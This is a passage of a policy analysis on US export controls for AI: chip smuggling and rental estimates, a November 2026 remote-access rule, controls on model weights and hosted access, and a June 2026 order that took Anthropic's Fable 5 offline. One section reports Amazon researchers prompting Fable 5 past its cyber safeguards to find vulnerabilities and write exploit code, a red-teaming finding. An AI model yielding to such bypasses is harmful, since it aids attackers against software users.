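*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips from 2022 to the end of 2025, and that about 9 million of these are commercially available to rent. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one.) The 9 million is the supply open to customers worldwide, so it is only an upper limit on Chinese rentals. Cloud companies rarely disclose who their customers are. If Chinese companies rented only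 7% of that supply, they would have about 630,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as much as the best estimate of everything smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Diversion usually starts with an apparently legal sale to a company outside China. The buyer may be a small reseller or a real cloud company that installs some of its chips and passes on the rest. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers there advertise openly, and researchers can study their sales as well as the original sales abroad.

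*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, identified 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings had a claimed stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the report describes these figures as patchy and probably unreliable. Its main estimate instead extrapolates from reported cases, using a simulation that repeatedly drew values from a range assigned to each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. The estimates for 2024 ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips, with a median of about 140,000.

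CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up 1% to 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. For running models, the median was 6%. The lower figure makes sense because China could still legally buy the H20 then, a chip that is weak at training but good at running models.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the count to the end of 2025 and made two estimates. The first starts from court documents and news reports about chips that left the legitimate trade:

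smuggled chips = chips in known cases × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If half of them reached China and a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the total reaching China is 564,000. That total would be 1.4 million if only a tenth is detected, or 176,000 if four-fifths is. Epoch AI's own model, which varies all these quantities at once, gives a median of about 530,000. The detection rate affects the estimate most, and Epoch AI had to base its central guess of 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

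The second estimate, about 700,000, multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. Epoch AI's combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

| H100-equivalents smuggled | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
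| Total to the end of 2025 | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for its count of dealers. All three rely on much the same news reports. Epoch AI's figures are higher mainly because it assumes smugglers moved newer chips.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the 282,000 chips on Epoch AI's list. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that faced no charges as of mid-November 2026. If the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres never went to China, the total falls to 171,000.

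Trade statistics offer a check that does not depend on court cases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for those two years. Some of the difference may have an innocent explanation, because China records imports by country of origin. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can therefore appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's figures as an export to Hong Kong.

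China very likely received at least 100,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and quite likely several times as many. Epoch AI estimates the computing power that China imported legally or made itself at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then be about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the range, a third at the median and more than half at the high end.

The US government has spent little on stopping this trade. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS's annual enforcement budget is $55 million. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify distributors and allow only approved shipping companies to carry the chips, which would make it harder for a shipment to disappear between seller and buyer. Prosecutions have increased,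 and by November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a statement the Department of Justice (2026) issued jointly with the Commerce Department.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Catching every smuggler would not stop people from renting chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed rental in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence for chips that go to certain data centres. The bureau still regulates the hardware, not the rental contract, so whoever sells, moves or operates the chips bears the legal duty.

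Take a server maker with an order for 2,000 H200s from a data-centre company in Japan, where such a shipment normally needs no licence. The rule works like this:

1. The seller finds out whom the data centre will serve. What matters is whether any customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. China is on that list, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. Access through a middleman counts too.
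2. If there are such customers, the seller looks at how much computing power they will get. The licence requirement applies above 12,000,000 TPP, the measure of chip performance that BIS also uses for its control list, added up over all the chips involved.
3. Linked data centres count as one. These are sites whose owner has networked them to share work and data as a single system, so splitting a large rental between two connected buildings doesn't help.
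4. The seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will serve such customers above the limit. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. A seller who never asks a suspicious buyer about its customers is therefore not safe.
5. If the data centre takes on a large Chinese customer a year later, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even if the original sale was perfectly legal.
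6. BIS decides each application case by case, with no presumption of refusal.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos and products a website shows each user. A Chinese social media company can still rent thousands of chips in Japan to run its feed if it meets reporting and due-diligence conditions. But many of these chips could also train a language model, so the exemption depends on somebody checking what the customer runs.

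Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that want to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much weaker if they are content with the chips they have. Morrison Foerster consider the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable. BIS had held for years that providing computing capacity was not an export.

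The rule seems to leave a gap inside the United States. BIS requires the licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, which would not cover an American company delivering chips from California to a data centre in Virginia. On that reading, a Chinese company could still rent chips in an American data centre. A week before the rule took effect, a group of senators urged Commerce to address American subsidiaries of Chinese companies as well as remote access and smuggling, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

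The rule's second part, which targets smuggling, now requires a licence to send any number of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exemption doesn't cover the first part of the rule, so Microsoft would still need a licence to supply a Chinese company with more than 12,000,000 TPP.

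The Commerce Department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system. President Trump went further on 20 November and said that his government would stop data centres from going abroad because China would end up with them all. He promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put them abroad, EconoTimes reported, but gave no details and had not yet briefed his officials. Such a ban would end the American AI Exports Program, which he set up to put American chips in foreign data centres.

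### What 12 million TPP can do

An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit also equals about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The first cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024 had 100,000 H100s, about 130 times the limit. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents in all, nearly 900 times the limit.

A developer with 760 H200s could not keep up with the frontier, but it could train a model that would have been good two years ago. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which it released in December 2024. The run took around two months on 2,048 H800s, about 2.7 times the limit. An H200 has the same TPP as an H800, so a developer just under the limit would need about five months for the same run, and it would have no chips left for the experiments that come before a training run.

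The limit of 760 chips could support about 13,000 of the software agents in the earlier example, each processing 10 million tokens a day on a model with 100 billion weights. That would be enough for a few large companies but not for a country. However, BIS counts each data centre separately unless the sites are linked. Small rentals in separate places are nearly useless for a single training run, which needs fast links between its chips, but they work well for answering users, because any site can handle a request. The rule is therefore likely to restrict Chinese training abroad more than the running of finished models.

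How much it restricts either depends on the licences BIS grants. The H200 approvals show how generous case-by-case review can be.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, founded in Singapore in 2023, buys Nvidia chips and sells cloud computing. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 after noticing signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation.

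No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful", and Singapore is still investigating the company, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Democrats on two House committees asked Commerce for records on how it handled the case. The government's joint statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials.

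The suspicion that Megaspeed smuggled chips rests largely on a gap between its imports and the chips Nvidia found at its sites. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment containing about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia had not visited, so Epoch AI allows that none may have been smuggled.

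If Megaspeed had rented Chinese companies all 86,000 chips that Nvidia did find, that alone would generally have been lawful before 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, a company of Megaspeed's size needs a licence once it supplies Chinese customers with about 1% of its chips. Inspectors can count servers to find out whether chips are missing, but they need customer contracts and usage records to find out who is using the rest.

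### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. It would also require exporters to tell BIS when they learn that chips have been diverted. It was still a bill when the House Select Committee on China recommended it in 2026 as a remedy for smuggling.

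A location check can use the time that a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that nobody can copy, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow response doesn't prove that the chip is elsewhere, because the network may be busy. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is in an allowed area, but BIS can use a failed check only to decide where to send an inspector.

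Nvidia objects to any requirement to build tracking or remote shutdown into its products. It argued in August 2025 that "backdoors" and "kill switches" would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. The concern about trust has some merit, because China's internet regulator had just summoned the company over possible security flaws in the H20. But a location check doesn't require a shutdown switch, and it reveals far less than the customer's name or the data on the chip would. CNAS proposes doing the check in software, with the owner periodically proving that the chip is outside China. In late 2025, Nvidia itself built optional software that can estimate a chip's location, so it is hard to argue that location checks are impractical.

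BIS may be able to start requiring location checks without the Act. CNAS suggests that the bureau could make them a condition of its export licences, and the November rule gives it many more licences to attach conditions to, including those for Malaysia and Singapore. Chips already abroad would be harder to cover. Location checks also don't show who is using a chip, so a company in Shenzhen may be using one that has been verified as being in Malaysia.

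### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of controlled items over the internet or through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS could then control chip rentals directly instead of relying on controls on chip shipments. That would give BIS a firmer legal basis and might close the gap for chips rented in Virginia data centres.

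After the House vote, the bill still needed Senate approval and the President's signature. Two Republicans and two Democrats backed the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. In November, senators were still asking Commerce to address remote access.

Cloud companies would bear most of the burden. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, tells them to expect more checks on customers and paperwork for individual transactions. A provider could reasonably worry that foreign customers will move to competitors with looser checks. The danger is real if the competitor uses Huawei chips, but smaller if it uses Nvidia chips, because American law applies to those wherever they are. In favour of the checks, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without identifying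 the customers.

Some supporters of chip controls would rather keep rental open. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue in *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, also published by CNAS, that a provider can monitor how much a tenant uses and cut it off in a crisis. It can do neither with an H200 in Shenzhen. This is a good argument for renting out chips to run models, but a weaker one for renting them out to train models, because the provider would have to recognise a dangerous training run and stop it before the customer downloads the weights.

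## Controls on model weights and on access to models

A Chinese developer that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia keeps the weights, and chip controls cannot recover them. The US government has twice tried to control models directly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the largest closed models, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic covered foreigners' use of two models over the internet.

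### Weights, know-how, access and outputs

A rule about AI models could cover the weights file, the know-how for training a model, hosted access, or the outputs, meaning the text and code that a model produces. The owner keeps much more control over some of these than over others:

| | Can others copy it? | Can a government see it move? | Can the owner take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Yes, in minutes | Hardly ever, since it looks like any other encrypted transfer | No |
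| Know-how | Yes, but people need months or years to learn it | It can see papers and job changes, but not conversations | No |
| Hosted access | No, the user has only an account | Not directly, but the provider can log every request | Yes, at once |
| Outputs | Yes | Only with the provider's help | No |

Hosted access is the easiest to control in practice but the hardest to describe as an export, because the model never leaves the provider's machines. Model weights are harder to control in practice, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. If a developer keeps its weights on its own servers, a control on the file does not affect ordinary users. It mainly affects the developer's foreign engineers, who may be the people it needs to fix a security problem. Rozenshtein warns that in the long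 run such a control would make it very difficult for American AI companies to secure foreign talent.

Know-how includes knowing how to mix the training data, how to keep a run on 50,000 chips from crashing, and which experiments aren't worth trying. The deemed-export rule can cover unpublished know-how. Strict enforcement would probably cause the same difficulty, since foreign researchers at American companies work with this know-how every day.

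Leading models can probably already write technical information that needs an export licence, according to the online law journal Just Security. But licensing is hard to apply to model outputs because it is designed for a known sender passing a fixed document to a known recipient. A model writes a new answer for each user, who may be anonymous, so nobody can classify the answer in advance. The only workable control is a filter that the provider runs, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

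### 4E091, the control on closed weights

In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS created entry 4E091, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand H100s would take about a month to perform that many operations. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, which is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or a twenty-fifth of the threshold.

Weights that a developer had made freely available were exempt whatever the size of the model, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. It also made the threshold adjustable. This was necessary because requiring a licence for a closed model weaker than a freely downloadable one would protect nothing.

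The control also covered weights that a developer produced abroad in a data centre with controlled American chips, and any fine-tuned or compressed version of them (BIS 2025). A French company training a large closed model in Paris on Nvidia hardware would have come under American law. But companies based in listed allied countries could receive controlled weights without an individual licence, provided they stored them in a building that met BIS's security guidelines and was not in China or another arms-embargoed country.

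BIS also warned cloud companies about renting out chips for training. If a customer from outside the United States and the listed allies wanted to train a model above the threshold, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to take the weights abroad. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. This addressed the main weakness in the argument for renting chips to China instead of selling them, which is that the customer can take the trained model away.

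The case for controlling model weights under 4E091 follows from the chip controls. Refusing to sell China the hardware for a 10²⁶-operation training run achieves less if someone can carry the resulting weights out of the country on a drive. American developers have reasons to keep copies of their weights abroad, since German users get faster responses from a data centre in Frankfurt than from one in Virginia. But a copy in a badly guarded building is easier to steal, so the rule's storage conditions may have mattered more than the licence requirement.

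There are three serious objections to the control on weights. First, developers of closed models already guard their weights because their business depends on it, and spies would steal them without applying for a licence, so the control might have added paperwork without much security. Second, the threshold was a poor measure of ability. If algorithms become four times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train one year can be matched the next with 2.5 × 10²⁵, which falls outside the control. The third objection was to the Diffusion Rule as a whole. From the New World, a newsletter, argued that restricting sales to most of the world would leave China as those countries' default partner, although it approved of the exemption for open models. This objection is much stronger against the caps on chips than against the licence for weights, which hardly any company wanted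 to sell.

No company ever had to comply with the Diffusion Rule. BIS had given exporters 120 days from publication to comply, and a year to meet the security guidelines on storing weights. Two days before the 120 days ran out, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS removed most of it in November 2026, though many accounts say that the administration rescinded it at the time of the announcement.

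### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners who use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past some of its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding on to officials. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability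 of a cyber weapon".

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could access either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

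Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses of this kind, and that recalling models because of them would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

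The dispute was about how much the bypass helped an attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could run the same models, so they could easily have exposed a false claim. The government's best reply is that officials could not know on 12 June whether the bypass would also unlock the more dangerous abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5.

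On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure in the United States could then use the less restricted model, while the public still could not use the safer one. On the same day another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was giving its new models first to a small group of partners, although no export order required it to.

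Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. In exchange for Commerce lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to find and deal with security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help draw up standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In its announcement that day, Anthropic also promised to expand government testers' early access to its most capable models.

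### A cyber rule in the form of an export rule

Officials said they were concerned that people would use Fable 5 for cyberattacks. The letter's terms, which covered every foreign country, including China, were poorly suited to this concern. If Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans, an American criminal could lawfully have gone on using Fable 5, while the security team of a German hospital could not have.

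One explanation, given in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, is that the government wanted the model offline for everyone and knew that Anthropic could obey only by shutting it down. The article quotes a report that an official wanted Fable 5 locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. If that is right, Commerce used export law because an is-informed letter was the quickest tool available, and no US law gave officials a general power to recall an AI model.

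The order may also have reflected a grudge against Anthropic. The administration reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other developers' models with comparable cyber abilities, and Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's "supply-chain risk" label. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. This doesn't show that officials invented the security concern. But a secret letter to one company is a bad way to handle a problem that several companies share, because outsiders can't tell whether officials acted out of caution or hostility.

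The June order is therefore nearly useless as a test of what export controls can do to Chinese AI. It matters legally, because Commerce claimed for the first time that letting someone use a model is an export.

### Is hosted access an export?

Mayer Brown identify two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security.
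- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for stated exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits a worry about Chinese or Russian spies, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for it. But that worry is no reason to require a licence for a Canadian. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS normally uses such letters to stop a company from supplying particular customers. BIS had never used one to cover every foreigner.

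The first ground is broader, but it applies only if there is an export to control. BIS's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using cloud software is not an export, were still on its website when Lutnick signed the letter. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology does not count as a "release" to a foreign person, because the technology has not been revealed. A user of Fable 5 sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code.

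Commerce could answer in two ways. First, it could say that a user can reproduce a model's abilities by collecting a huge number of its answers and training a rival model on them. Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison from the existing regulations. A patient engineer can reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule covers source code and not object code. If the chance of reconstructing a program does not make it a controlled release, the chance of imitating a model should not either. This argument is persuasive about the wording of the rule but less persuasive about the danger, because imitating a model costs much less than training one from scratch.

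The other answer, which Rozenshtein raised, does not depend on what a user can see. Export law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 tells a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, those instructions are themselves technology, and Anthropic has plainly released them. This is the government's best theory, but it supports a control only on the dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest. Lutnick did not attempt this. He named the two models without saying which controlled items their answers would help anyone to make.

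The House passed the Remote Access Security Act five months before Commerce acted as though BIS already had the power to control remote use. This suggests that the House thought existing law did not cover remote use, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubtful point.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. This was a natural argument because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from ordinary judicial review. The company also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from a separate set of emergency economic powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so there was little left for the court to block.

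Hosted access therefore has much the same legal status as it did before June, except that every provider now knows Commerce is willing to treat it as an export. BIS avoided the issue in its November rule on rented chips by regulating the hardware. Mayer Brown suggest that BIS could control models in a more orderly way by publishing a temporary entry on the control list, in a category it keeps for new technologies, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Companies would then know in advance what needs a licence, though it would still be unclear whether a user's prompt and the model's reply amount to an export.

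### Why published weights escape export law

Under the Export Administration Regulations, technology and software that anyone can get without restriction count as "published" and fall outside BIS's authority. The rule long predates AI and has a practical basis, since a licence requirement for a file that anyone can download would restrict only people who chose to comply.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes a similar point about safety, noting that users can remove a published model's safeguards and nobody can recall the model. If Anthropic had published the model, the bypass it fixed in two weeks on its own servers would have stayed open permanently in every downloaded copy.

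A government that wants to control open weights therefore has to act before publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if officials choose the right chokepoints. BIS could remove model weights from the exemption for published software, as it once did with strong encryption. A developer would then need permission to post its weights. Because this would restrict what Americans may publish at home, it raises a First Amendment question.

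In the leading case, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley in the 1990s, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised, but the export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges held that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The decision is well known, but it does not bind other courts.

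Whether it would help an AI developer depends on how similar weights are to source code. An essay in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights are only instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* describes as weak the opposing view that weights are like other software code and that banning their distribution therefore censors speech.

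The distinction between code and weights is partly sound, because nobody can learn an idea by reading a list of 100 billion numbers. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, and a court could regard that as part of scientific communication. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) concludes that the status of weights is unclear, but that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections even so. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in 1965, when it required the censor to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and go promptly to a judge. An order like the June letter, with no published reasons and no deadline, would easily fail that test if weights were held to be speech.

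In the summer of 2026 some administration officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Export controls would be poorly suited to this because the models come from China, so in practice the restriction would have to be a ban on using them in the United States. The AI industry campaigned against the idea. Tech Policy Press agreed that a ban would be a mistake, but argued that developers of open models, like those of closed models, should still have to reduce the risks of their products.

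### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published draft changes to their own export control list (Announcement No. 48). The draft covers 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster explained that the draft covers transferring a listed model's underlying technology or installing it on servers abroad, but not using the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Developers who publish their weights would get a licence automatically. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already completed registration to publish their models and license them overseas.

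| | US Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending closed weights abroad | Licence above 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for allies | Licence for two models | Covered for listed technologies |
| Hosted access for foreigners | Not covered | Licence for two models | Not covered |
| Publishing weights | Exempt | Did not arise | Automatic licence |

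China's draft puts the boundary between a service and an export about where BIS put it from 2009 until June 2026. Both governments had commercial reasons for putting it there. Their companies sell access abroad, and requiring a licence for each foreign customer would ruin that business.

An automatic licence also differs from an exemption, though a developer may notice no difference at first. The developer must still apply to the ministry, so the ministry knows what is about to be published, and it can stop granting licences automatically without a new law. American companies that build on Chinese open models would keep the versions they have already downloaded, but they would depend on Beijing to keep licensing new ones.

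### Can a weight control delay a rival that trains its own models?

A control on weights can slow a Chinese developer only if the developer would otherwise have got hold of the weights. It would not have bought them, because American developers of closed models do not sell their best weights to Chinese competitors. The control therefore matters mainly if it makes theft less likely, for example by forcing companies to store their weights in better-guarded buildings. Very roughly:

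expected delay = fall in the chance of theft × months that the stolen weights would have saved

Suppose a Chinese developer needs eight months to match a new American model by its own efforts, but could have the weights after one month if a thief stole them, saving seven months. If a control on weights cuts the chance of theft from 20% to 10%, the expected delay it causes is 0.7 months, or about three weeks. For a developer that could match the model in three months, the expected delay falls to six days, and for one that needs two years, it rises to more than two months. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The control causes less delay for developers that could match the model sooner, so it holds back China, the policy's main target, less than it holds back countries that can't train strong models.

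Weight security is worth more than the example suggests, because the formula leaves out some of what a thief gains. A developer can use a stolen model to write code and training data for its next model, and one that steals each new American model stays permanently close behind. Weight security works better alongside chip controls than in place of them, because the developer still needs chips to deploy a stolen model widely. Stealing a single model gives no lasting lead, since the developer still has to learn how to train the next one, mostly from its own experiments, published research and engineers who change jobs.

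When controls on hosted access cut a Chinese lab off from an American coding model, the lab loses a tool that speeds up its research and the chance to train on the model's answers. But Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so the June order took away nothing that Chinese labs could openly buy. Labs that used Fable 5 through middlemen lost it for less than three weeks.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 within a day of the order and advertised it as free of borders, according to Lawfare. Training takes months, so the order can have influenced only the timing of the release and the sales pitch. It was still a good pitch to foreign companies that had suddenly lost access to a model.

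A control on weights or access holds back people who cannot train a model, such as a criminal gang, only until somebody publishes an equally capable open model. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the June order could add some friction and delay but little more. On a British government test that simulates a multi-step cyberattack, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two attempts out of ten and an earlier Mythos model in three. A gap that small closes quickly, and Kimi K2.7 had already closed it on the task in Amazon's report.

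The remaining option is to stop American developers from publishing weights. Just Security argues that this probably could not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. That conclusion seems right for 2026, when the most capable open-weight models are Chinese and Chinese developers have little to gain from downloading weaker American ones. It would need reconsidering if an American developer were about to publish a model well ahead of anything in China, because this would give Chinese developers the result of a training run that the chip controls were meant to stop them from carrying out.

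## Copying through model outputs, theft and data security

A Chinese developer that can't get an American model's weights can still collect the model's answers and train on them, a practice known as distillation. US officials often mention it together with the theft of weights or trade secrets, and with the exposure of data that people entrust to Chinese models or hardware. All three are security problems, but they need different remedies:

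| Claim | Remedy that fits | Effect of chip controls | Effect of controls on weights or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms copy US models through their outputs | Account checks, limits on what the model reveals, fraud prosecutions | Fewer chips to train on the answers, but no obstacle to collecting them | A licence for weights misses it; an access ban works only if providers can identify users |
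| Someone steals weights or trade secrets | Guarded servers, staff vetting, prosecutions | A stolen model is harder to run at scale | Useful if they force companies to store weights more safely |
| Data sent to Chinese models or hardware leaks | Rules on which products agencies and companies may use | None | None |

### How one model learns from another's answers

Suppose a developer wants its own model (the student) to repair software as well as a stronger model does (the teacher). It would proceed roughly like this:

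1. It collects tasks, such as 100,000 software bugs with tests that show whether a repair works.
2. It sends each task to the teacher and saves the answer, if possible with the reasoning that led to it.
3. It runs the tests and throws away the answers that fail.
4. It trains the student on the rest, adjusting the weights to make the teacher's text more probable.
5. It lets the student practise on new tasks, perhaps with the teacher grading the attempts.

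Step 4 is ordinary next-token training on text that the teacher wrote. For an answer of n tokens, the program reduces

error = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's first token, and so on. A token to which the student already gave a 90% chance adds about 0.1 to the error, while one to which it gave 1% adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where it would have written something else. A company distilling its own model can also copy the probabilities of all the tokens the teacher might have written. An outsider normally sees only the text and learns less from each example.

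Even a few thousand examples can be useful. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The case comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

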